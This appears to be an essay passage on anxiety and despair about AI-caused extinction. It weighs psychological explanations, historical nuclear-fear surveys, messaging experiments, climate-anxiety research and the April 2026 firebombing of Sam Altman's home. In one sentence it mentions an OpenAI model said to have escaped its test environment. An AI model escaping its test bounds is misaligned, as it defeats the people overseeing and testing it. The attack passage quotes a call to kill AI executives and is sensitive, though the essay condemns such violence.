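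Ruby recommends a version called exposure and response prevention to people who can't think about anything except doom. They face whatever sets off the fear but hold back from the rituals they use to relieve it. One reader replied that Ruby's own approach sounded obsessive-compulsive, with mental rituals for keeping a high p(doom) in mind, and suggested that a suitable exposure for Ruby might be privately imagining for a few minutes that p(doom) is close to zero. A stranger can't diagnose anyone from an essay, but the suggestion is useful for people who check AI news all day. They may think they are facing the facts when the checking has become their way of calming down.

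One treatment for ordinary worry combines accepting feelings with not dwelling on them. Therapists ask patients to postpone their worries to a set time and place. Duleba does much the same when she sets her grief aside and returns to it later, and Ruby's rule also allows people to put their feelings aside for a while. A mother could set aside half an hour on Sundays to read about AI, feel whatever she feels and decide whether to do anything. If she becomes afraid while putting her son to bed on Tuesday, she can tell herself that the worry has to wait until Sunday. But she does have to return to it on Sunday, because if she keeps skipping the half hour, she is only avoiding the subject.

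## The claim that the despair has other causes than AI

A mother who puts off her worries about AI until Sunday assumes AI is their cause. Some people doubt this. She may have an older fear that she now connects with AI, or she may have picked up a new version of an old story about the end of the world. If she works on AI safety, she may just be overworked and unsure of her job. Any of these could be true even if AI is as dangerous as she thinks.

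### An older fear

A LessWrong user called Valentine wrote "Here's the Exit" (2022) for people who are terrified of AI and want to stop feeling that way. He had been in that state himself in 2015 and 2016, when even the way a rationality workshop dealt with its garbage seemed to him to affect whether humanity would survive. He got out only after a brush with severe depression.

Valentine thinks many frightened people carry a pain that has nothing to do with AI and that their bodies treat as unbearable. Thinking about AI lets them attribute the pain to something outside themselves and gives their minds something to work on. This is a relief, and often a thrill, but it doesn't remove the pain, so the feeling comes back and they have to think about AI again. He calls this an addiction, like that of a drinker who numbs a feeling of inadequacy with alcohol but feels just as inadequate when sober.

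Valentine proposes a test based on the body's stress response, in which a pounding heart and quick breathing prepare a person to fight or run within minutes. If someone has this response when thinking about AI, though nothing she does in the next few minutes will affect her survival, he thinks she is reacting to something other than her real surroundings. He also points out that the same news of a shooting makes some people sad and others fall apart, so the difference must come from the people hearing it.

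His remedy is slow. When thoughts of AI come up, she should pause, notice her feet and her breathing, let herself feel the fear in her body for a few seconds, and then carry on with her day. He says repeatedly that he isn't denying the risk from AI, but he thinks people in this state can't see the problem clearly and will make it worse. He later told a reader that there was basically no point in working on AI risk before dissolving this pattern, or at least being able to stop it from taking control.

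Some readers recognized themselves or people they knew. One said the advice would have helped them enormously in the past, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, and made real progress on the problem only after learning to stop. A third knew two environmentalists who seemed to have an anxiety disorder but blamed their distress on the state of the planet, so they never asked a doctor about it.

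Others did not recognize themselves in the post. Several expected AI to wipe out humanity but had no such inner turmoil, and one simply wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. Another felt so little fear that they worried they might not really believe in the danger, so they tried picturing the catastrophe and felt a calm sadness.

One reader objected to the test by imagining a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a five-digit lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one second each would take almost 28 hours, so nothing he does in the next few minutes is likely to save him, but he is in real danger. Someone replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help him with the lock. That is true, but people can panic about real dangers even when panic is useless. The comparison with the shooting has a similar weakness. If an earthquake brings down one house and not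 the one next door, bad foundations may explain the difference, but neither house would have fallen without the earthquake.

Readers also disliked the suggestion that people must heal before they can help. One thought that most of the good work in history came from people who were still coming to terms with their emotions. Another warned, from experience, that working through old trauma can paralyze a person as much as worrying about AI can. Valentine replied that he meant one specific pattern, not trauma in general.

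His claim is also hard to disprove. He wrote that the need for an answer about the real AI problem comes from the addiction, so a reader who asks for one seems to confirm the diagnosis. Someone sensibly asked for a list of signs that people could check in themselves, which would make it possible to count how many people the diagnosis fits. The post describes some people convincingly, but nobody will know how many until someone does this.

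### Expecting the end of the world before AI

Many people who never think about AI expect the world to end soon. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 American adults for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, and nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the sample doesn't mirror the country. But StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) notes that national polls found a similar share of Americans, 29% to 39%, who believe they are living in the end times.

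The questionnaire measures how near respondents feel the end is, whether they think people will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control they believe they have over it, and whether they expect it to be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one type of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal, or technological (which included AI). They asked how severe the risk was, how much of it the respondent would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures such as martial law or spending a tenth of national income on the problem.

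Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more severe risks, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing also tended to support such measures.

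"The end of the world" meant different things to different respondents. Billet told DW for *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some mean the collapse of civilization, and some mean a change that leads to utopia. This may be part of the reason why a third of his sample expects the end within a lifetime, although the median American in Coleman and colleagues' research put the chance of extinction this century at only 5%. (The two figures could both be right even if everyone meant extinction, because a median hardly changes when a minority is very sure.)

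Surveys about nuclear war produced similar numbers 40 years earlier. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes yearly surveys of 16,000 to 19,000 American high school seniors. Between 1976 and 1982, the share who thought nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate in their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. Yet most of the class of 1982 agreed that humanity had come through tough times before and would do so again. In West Germany, about half of people aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, found that a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast.

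Even then, many young people's first fear was for someone close to them. When Californian students rated 20 possible worries in 1983, the death of a parent came first, bad grades second and nuclear war third. Students in Toronto also put a parent's death ahead of nuclear war.

Many adults were pessimistic too. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, but only 29% did by 1989. In telephone surveys in 1990, the more people feared nuclear war, the less likely they were to be saving money, much like the AI researchers who have stopped paying into pensions.

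A cultural explanation based on these figures works better for the belief that AI will end humanity than for the despair. If a third of people expect the end in any decade, whatever the threat of the day, some would expect it from AI even if AI were harmless. But in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most adults seldom worried about nuclear war, although people in one city gave it a one-in-three chance in their lifetimes and most Americans didn't expect to survive one. She compares them to a friend of hers who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and went on with her normal life. Billet's questionnaire doesn't measure how often people think about the end, so it can't settle the matter either. His nonreligious respondents also felt that the end was less near than religious people did, whereas most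 rationalists who expect an AI catastrophe are not religious.

### A closed circle

Some skeptics blame a much smaller culture, that of people who expect AI to cause extinction. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, written soon after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Hamiel (2026) calls the idea that AI will soon kill everyone preposterous. He argues that people believe it because they have seen so many films about murderous robots that the plot feels likely, because they hear mostly from others who agree, and because writers who win an audience by predicting doom have a reason to predict more of it. He also suspects, as many do, that AI companies welcome such talk as advertising.

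Some evidence fits this explanation poorly. One of Valentine's readers, who does expect a catastrophe, prefers stories about pioneers and new inventions and is disappointed that reality doesn't match them. In the AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median risk of 5%. A closed circle can't easily explain that estimate, though it could explain much of the difference between 5% and 95%.

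One effective altruist who takes the risk seriously was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of which arguments people find and pass on. If 100 clever people spend years looking for reasons why AI will kill everyone and five look for reasons why it won't, the community will know many more good arguments for doom, whatever the truth is. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts, since each link adds uncertainty.

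The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* compares talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. It predicts that in 2028 life will look basically as it did when the post appeared, and that people will say AGI is taking slightly longer than they thought but is just around the corner. This challenge is fairer than most because it names a date, although the post admits that "basically" is hard to define. The comparison is only half right, because although the mood may go around in a loop, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has kept growing.

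### An ordinary hard job

People who work on AI safety may also be unhappy for the same reasons as other ambitious young people with demanding jobs. In 2026 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Greenberg's survey of people working on large global problems with research on early-career academics, using studies that a chatbot had found. The commenter thought that people in AI safety may like to blame their distress on the weight of the world's fate because that is more flattering than blaming long hours, poor boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status.

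One of the academic figures comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined earlier research on PhD students. The other two come from international surveys, one of about 6,300 PhD students in 2019 and one of postdocs in 2020, during the pandemic.

| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
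|---|---|---|
| Rest | 68% have trouble switching off from work | Almost half of PhD students say their university has a long-hours culture |
| Depression | 29% chose "hopelessness or depression" from a list | 24% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Anxiety | 54% chose "anxiety or worry" from a list | 17% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving research over work-related mental health concerns |

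Only the last row compares similar questions. Someone can tick "anxiety or worry" on a list with much milder anxiety than a high score on a clinical questionnaire requires, so the third row doesn't show that people in Greenberg's survey are three times as anxious. Very few of the survey's respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder, and by that standard the PhD students may be worse off. Results for academics also vary widely between studies. Inside Higher Ed mentions a 2018 study in which 39% of a group made up mostly of PhD students scored in the range for moderate to severe depression, compared with 6% of the general population on the same scale.

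Someone replied that early-career academics have bad pay, little security and too many rivals, whereas AI safety is well funded, so if people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those troubles, something else must be hurting them, perhaps the subject itself. The commenter answered that only part of the field has stable jobs. One estimate counted about 1,100 full-time positions at AI safety organizations in 2025, while fellowships were expected to have at least 2,000 places for researchers in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, a well-known training program, now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, down from about 15%. It followed up with 18 people from one group five months after their extended fellowships. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, three had jobs at established organizations and three were unemployed.

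Competition for status probably makes this worse. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people who think their community admires hard work may compete to push themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it.

So working conditions alone can make people about this unhappy, though that doesn't prove they do so here. The two causes are also hard to separate. Another commenter pointed out that the sense of enormous stakes is what makes people change careers and work so hard. If a researcher works 70 hours a week because she thinks humanity may die, and the hours exhaust her, then both the belief and the job contribute to her unhappiness. A third person, who had a normal job in Philadelphia, felt a much more visceral sadness when trying to help with AI safety than when caring about poverty or animal welfare. That suggests the subject matters too, although this person also had almost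 nobody nearby who understood.

Working conditions can't explain everyone's distress. They explain the guilt and the trouble switching off much better than they explain a mother's fear that her son won't live to grow up, and many frightened parents have never worked in the field.

### Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if a woman fears AI because her childhood was frightening, AI may still kill her, as Valentine is careful to say. To show that she is wrong, a skeptic has to answer her arguments. Hamiel tries to do this when he complains that believers never explain how AI would cause extinction, but that complaint is separate from his remarks about films and bubbles.

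If someone relies on other people's beliefs, it does matter why they hold them. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance that AI is extremely dangerous at 10%, then finds that a community she respects is in despair. If the community would despair 90% of the time when the danger was real and only 10% of the time when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate to 50%. If it would despair 60% of the time even without any danger, she should raise it only to about 14%. Learning that the despair has other causes should therefore move her estimate back toward 10%, but not below it. Plenty of people have a salary or a pleasant life that makes it easier not to believe in the danger, so their calm is weak evidence too.

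Many people find past false alarms more persuasive. The world has outlived every prediction of its end, so they see no reason to worry about this one. But nobody would be here to record a correct prediction. Suppose 1,000 planets each face ten threats in turn, and every threat has a 20% chance of killing everybody on the planet. About 107 planets would survive all ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107), and their people would remember ten false alarms, just as they would if the threats had never been real.

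The record may still be some evidence of safety. A safe planet is certain to survive and a dangerous one has an 11% chance, so a person who finds herself alive might conclude that her planet is probably safe. Philosophers disagree about whether she can reason this way. The argument for discounting the record also applies only to threats that would leave nobody alive. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so 40 years without one is evidence that the gloomiest forecasts of 1983 were too high, but only modest evidence, because people who gave war a 50% chance should have expected no war half the time. About a third of the high school class of 1982 expected annihilation in their lifetime, and they are only in their early sixties now, so they could still be right.

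### Mood and forecasts

A low mood is a better reason to doubt one's own p(doom). In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had just read a sad news story gave higher estimates of how often others die from various causes, including ones unrelated to the story. A happy story lowered the estimates.

Research on nuclear fear suggests that mood and belief go together outside the laboratory too. Diamond and Bachman, who analyzed the American high school surveys, found that "nuclear anxiety" was two things. According to Powell's master's thesis, they used "concern" for worrying often about nuclear war, and "despair" for thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't survive. According to the summary of *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, the two were nearly unrelated. Concerned students took more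 interest in government and felt more able to influence it. Despairing students had lower self-esteem, were more alienated from politics and showed more signs of poor mental health. A high p(doom) is closer to despair than to concern in this sense, since it is a prediction rather than a habit of worrying.

These surveys can't show which came first. Fiske notes that nuclear anxiety may make people vulnerable, or that people who are vulnerable for other reasons may fix on the nuclear threat. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) followed 626 Finnish teenagers for five years, starting just before the Gulf War of 1991. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42% later scored high enough on a questionnaire to suggest a common mental disorder, compared with 24% of those who had never feared it. The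 odds were still about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for each teenager's general anxiety. The fear therefore came before the measured illness and wasn't just a sign of an anxious temperament. But the researchers accept that both may have come from a vulnerability they didn't measure, and fewer than half of the original respondents had agreed to be followed.

### Telling the explanations apart

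A similar study of AI could do better by asking the same people every few weeks about their mood, p(doom), timelines, working hours and job security. Ideally, it would include some people who have not yet heard the arguments. If Valentine is right about most of them, those who become terrified will be those who were already anxious, and their mood will usually drop before their p(doom) rises. If the closed circle is the cause, people's estimates will rise after they join the community and gradually fall after they leave, even when AI news is the same for everyone. If the job is the cause, a researcher who gets a permanent post will feel much better while her p(doom) stays the same, and colleagues who work on animal welfare will be about as unhappy as she was. If AI itself is the cause, even calm people with secure jobs and few worried friends will feel worse after a major advance.

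Researchers could test the influence of mood more directly by treating half of a group of frightened people for anxiety, without discussing whether AI is dangerous. If the treated half felt better but kept the same p(doom), mood would have had little influence on their forecasts. If their p(doom) also fell, mood had probably been raising it.

The mother could try a small version of this at home by writing down her p(doom) every Sunday, along with how she slept and how her week went. If she writes 30% after good weeks and 60% after bad ones, although nothing about AI has changed, she still won't know which figure is closer to the truth, but she will have a reason not to cash in her pension after a bad week.

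## Whether distress helps or hinders action

Someone who believes AI may end humanity may want to be less afraid, but worry that they would then do less about it. Some people who write about the danger would advise keeping the fear, because it fits the facts and prompts people to act. Others think fear is meant for short emergencies and wears people out if it lasts for years.

One effective altruist on the first side argues that despair and general anxiety make people wait passively, while anger and a sense of betrayal make them look for allies. The writer compares this passivity to an animal playing dead, which may deter a predator but won't stop an AI company. The writer thinks outrage is an appropriate response to companies that impose outrageous risks on everyone, and that effective altruists who forbid it leave themselves with little except despair. The writer admits that anger also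 divides people into camps, clouds their judgment and can lead to violence. Someone replied that knowing what is true matters more than having motivating emotions when the two conflict.

An emotion can be "appropriate" because it fits its object or because it is good to feel, and the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that people often confuse the two. Fear fits a high cliff even if it makes a climber more likely to slip. Amia Srinivasan similarly argued in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that people can be right to be angry even when their anger will make things worse for them. A safety researcher might likewise be right to feel fear even if it ruined her work. But just as a widow who is right to grieve may still enjoy her breakfast, the researcher can believe that fear fits the danger without trying to feel it all day.

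### Where to set the dial

Rodriguez told Spencer Greenberg that part of her still sees constant fear as the correct response, and that she finds it hard to give up the idea that fear and guilt make her work as hard as she should. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularize cognitive behavioral therapy. Burns had noticed that some patients resist treatment because they suspect the therapist wants to eliminate their fear, so he asks them to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel and to say where they would set it. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero.

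Her answer shows that she wants to be less afraid, but not how much fear would make her most useful. Someone tired of fear has an obvious motive to think she would work just as well without it.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that constant watchfulness prepares people for drastic action but is unhealthy as a permanent state and can even upset digestion. An Olympic athlete who cares only about winning still takes days off, because training at full effort every day leads to injury. Suppose fear makes a researcher work ten extra hours a week for three months, and exhaustion then makes her work five hours a week less than usual. By the end of the ninth month, she will have lost all the extra hours she gained. These numbers are invented, and real people may tire much sooner or later.

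He makes a similar case against guilt, which he calls "dirty fuel", a term he borrowed from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. He concedes that many high achievers succeed by being harsh with themselves, and that giving this up is frightening when it has always worked. But he thinks it does a lot of psychological harm and may end in burnout. He suggests trying other ways of motivating oneself, such as working with a friend or following one's curiosity, on small, unimportant tasks first.

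Rodriguez attributed some of her guilt to believing that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg also likes to feel special, and suspects that this desire motivates a fair number of people who work on large problems. The desire to feel special can also get in the way. For example, three people trying to save a drowning child might knock one another over because each wants to be the rescuer.

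Fear can also keep people busy without making anyone safer. Greenberg has a friend who is still terrified of flying even though he flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports before every flight and cancels if they look doubtful, so he learns that flying is safe if he checks constantly. Greenberg thinks people who follow every piece of AI news are doing much the same. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, the news only reminds them of a danger they already knew about. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

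Some people in Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work on the problem. A couple complained that they could report how hard the work was on their mental health, but not that it had helped. Greenberg connects this with behavioral activation, a treatment in which depressed people schedule activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. The treatment has good evidence behind it, including an English trial of 440 depressed adults, published by David Richards and colleagues in 2016, in which it worked about as well as cognitive behavioral therapy. But the activities don't have to address whatever makes people despair, and can include dinner with friends.

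The respondents' remarks are much weaker evidence than the trial. The respondents were all still in the field, and people who became more anxious because of the work may already have left. Starting work also usually brings colleagues and a routine, either of which could have helped.

### What warnings about extinction do to readers

The most direct experiment on fear and AI was done around 2023. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI or no article. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasized promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

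| What she measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How high readers rated the risk | The frightening article raised it most |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; the hopeful one did best, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause | The frightening article raised it most |
| Intention to read more or talk to someone about it | The frightening and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

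The frightening article raised the share of readers who gave the risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%. It also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of that among people who read no article.

Because Johanna assigned the articles at random, she can show that reading them changed people's answers, but it is harder to show that fear caused the change. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and the hopeful one left its readers more convinced that regulation would work, which seems to explain part of its success. One reader of her results pointed out that because she used only one article for each emotion, some other difference in the writing could be responsible. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

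Larger experiments have since tested whether talk of extinction reduces other worries. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risk and some about present threats. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) found that the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms such as bias. Participants remained more worried about the present harms. These experiments also used random assignment, so they are good evidence of how headlines affect opinions within a few minutes, but those effects may not last.

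Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while messages about extinction had the lowest average score.

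This method can only rank messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 had moved people to act. It also relies on people knowing what would move them. Because children and extinction were separate themes, the test provides little evidence about how parents respond to the idea that AI may kill their own children, which is the form the fear takes for many of them.

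Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive. They base this on terror management theory, but when 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments for the Many Labs 4 project, they found little or no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, which seems a more solid reason. A 1983 television film about nuclear war might appear to contradict this because it moved the public, but they note that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. They also suggest that members of the AI safety community, who did act after hearing about extinction, may be unusual in being able to do so.

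Engagious, a consultancy, reached a similar conclusion from focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then turning to catastrophe. This might be good advice, but focus groups can't show that the order affected people's reactions.

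Longer contact with the arguments may shift people's views more than a headline does, at least among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after the event, held at Harvard, the median attendee put the risk from unimpeded AI development at 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. Only 89 people answered both surveys, there was no comparison group, and Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, co-wrote the book that the event was about. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts who were given articles on safety to read became slightly more concerned, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

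None of these studies checked whether anyone later wrote to a politician or changed jobs, and none followed frightened readers for months to see whether they were still acting. The best available evidence on both points is about climate change.

### Anxiety about the climate

Caroline Hickman, Elizabeth Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021). Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey didn't measure what they did about the climate.

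In *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (2022), Charles Ogunbode and colleagues analyzed answers from 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about climate change had worse mental well-being in 31 countries. They also did more for the environment in their private lives in 24 countries, but were more involved in activism in only 12. A 2025 meta-analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues, which combined 94 studies of about 170,000 people, also linked climate anxiety to lower well-being and more climate action.

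In these studies, anxiety is linked more consistently to lower well-being than to activism. But the studies are observational, so they can't show that anxiety caused anyone to act. People who care more about the climate may both worry more and do more. Activism could also cause anxiety by exposing people to more news about floods and other disasters.

Anger looks more useful than anxiety in surveys of this kind, as the effective altruist who defends outrage would expect. Samantha Stanley and colleagues surveyed 5,483 Australians for *From anger to action* (2021). People who were angrier about climate change did more activism and had better mental health, while those who were more anxious or depressed about it had lower well-being. This too is only a correlation, and perhaps people who feel well are better able to turn distress into anger.

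Experiments give less reason to think that negative emotions help people act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. Reading alarming facts meant to stir up negative emotions increased sharing of climate information by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious task on a screen to have real trees planted. None of the interventions increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it. Frightening posts about AI may likewise be shared widely without leading people to do anything tedious.

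Fear can change behavior in other areas, though. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined experiments, mostly on health, with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which means a random person who saw one would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The messages worked better when they included steps people could take against the danger, and when the recommended action only had to be done once. This fits Greenberg's view fairly well, because fear may get someone to book a vaccination, but a career in AI safety means doing difficult things every week for years.

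Someone worried about the climate can insulate their house and feel that it helped a little, but few people know of anything comparable they could do to make AI safer. The climate studies may therefore make anxiety about AI look more productive than it is.

### Two kinds of hope

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, found that the effects of hope depend on what people base it on. For *Hope and climate change* (2012), she surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults. Those who were hopeful because they thought their own actions mattered, or because they trusted others to act, did more for the environment, even after she accounted for their values, knowledge and the influence of friends and family. Those who were hopeful because they thought climate change was exaggerated did less.

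This distinction applies to AI. A programmer may be hopeful because safety research is making progress, or because he has decided that chatbots are overrated. Either way, he would tell a pollster he feels hopeful, so a survey that doesn't ask why would group people who are likely to help with people who aren't.

Ojala also studied how 293 Swedish 12-year-olds coped with climate change, using categories close to Lazarus and Folkman's. Children who looked for things they could do were more engaged but also felt worse, apparently because they worried more. Children who found meaning, for example by reminding themselves that people had become more aware of the problem, were both more engaged and happier. Among the children who did most to solve the problem, those who also found meaning were less distressed.

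These results are also correlational, so cheerful children may simply find meaning more easily. But the results give reason to doubt that people have to choose between caring about a threat and feeling well. They also complicate the idea that action cures anxiety, because children who tried to solve the problem tended to be more distressed unless they had some other source of strength.

### Help for people who work on AI safety

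If distress mostly gets in the way of work, treating it could make people in AI safety more productive as well as happier. One effective altruist asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 how much output the field loses to poor mental health. The model's estimate was 6% to 7%, with a range from about 3% to 13%. This is a guess based on other guesses, and the person who asked thought the real figure might be higher.

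The best-known attempt to help is by Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs free groups in which peers guide one another through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. In 2026 it decided to make people in AI safety one of its main audiences and planned a first round of groups for November. Based on earlier groups of effective altruists and similarly ambitious people, its operations lead estimates that participants gain four to eight productive hours a week.

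That would be remarkable, because a 6.5% loss from a 40-hour week is 2.6 hours. About half of Greenberg's respondents said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, so if that half accounted for the whole loss, each of them would be losing about five hours a week. The groups would have to restore most of those hours, or even more than were lost. At the top of the model's range, the same people would be losing ten hours, which would make the claim easier to believe.

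The claim also comes from the organization itself, which reports no comparison with similar people who didn't join. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Those who finish a free course run by friendly peers may also want to say it worked. The claim is therefore much weaker evidence than the trials of acceptance therapy with seriously ill patients.

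The evidence for guided self-help in general is more promising than the data on these groups. In 2010 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 21 trials, with 810 participants in total, that compared guided self-help with face-to-face therapy for depression and anxiety, and found practically no difference. Those participants had clinical problems, which few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have, and their guides weren't always comparable to a fellow effective altruist. Still, a charity with several groups and a waiting list could test its own program cheaply by randomly choosing who starts first and comparing the two sets of people before the second begins.

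Low use of the available help may be a bigger problem than a shortage of it. One directory for effective altruists lists about 80 therapists and coaches, yet a coach who has worked with the community for nearly five years has had only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences. Rethink Wellbeing also says it struggles to reach people. Perhaps people who feel guilty about resting feel just as guilty about spending an hour a week on therapy.

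Working with colleagues can sometimes be a form of support. Someone from another industry where mistakes can be deadly described regular meetings where people from rival companies worked through the same safety problems. The person realized later that the meetings had made the burden feel shared, although nobody had set them up to comfort anyone.

### The attack of April 2026

Very occasionally, someone who fears extinction from AI may turn to violence. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threatened to burn down the company's headquarters, where police arrested him. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt at either place.

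Court documents describe writings in which the suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home opposed AI and warned of "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Police say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (Gold, 2026). Before the attack, he had also said in a podcast interview that AI would probably end the human race.

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and he could face 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer called the case a property crime at best, and his parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). His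 lawyer told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, Courthouse News reports. She said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to Newsday.

At a July 8 hearing, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer said the defense wasn't seeking this for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

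Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, said the man had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as ambiguous.

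Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that apocalyptic talk makes such violence more likely. People who believe the end is near will accept more extreme measures, and some come to think that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams sees this pattern in the Islamic State and in white supremacist groups that hope to hasten society's collapse. The Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, are a closer example. Their leader came out of the rationalist community and had come to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams blames company executives in particular for using apocalyptic language while continuing to race one another, and writes that they should be open about the risks but rely on facts rather than fear.

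These cases can't show that the language caused the violence, because Abrams picked them for being violent. In the Politico survey that September, 37% of American adults, or roughly 100 million people, saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Billet and colleagues found a link between expecting the end soon and supporting extreme measures, but they asked about government measures such as martial law. If the man in San Francisco was psychotic, he might have built his fears around something else had he never heard of AI, or warnings about AI may have given him a target. A single case can't settle this, and attacks are so rare that even comparing the months before and after September's warnings would reveal little.

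The advice to use facts and not fear is also hard to follow for someone who thinks the facts are frightening. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has to say so if she is to be open about the risk. But she can say it calmly, and without suggesting that the emergency justifies acts that would normally be wrong. That suggestion is the part of apocalyptic thinking that Abrams has most reason to fear. Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher than hers, yet he argues that violence wouldn't save anyone.

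Moderators of online forums can't easily tell which frightened members are dangerous. Suppose one member in 100,000 is dangerous, and moderators flag every dangerous person but also 1% of the harmless ones. They will flag about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Treating them all as suspects would be cruel and would teach other members to hide their despair. A private message asking how the person is doing would take little effort, and many of the thousand might be glad of it.

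## Whether life keeps its meaning if humanity has no future

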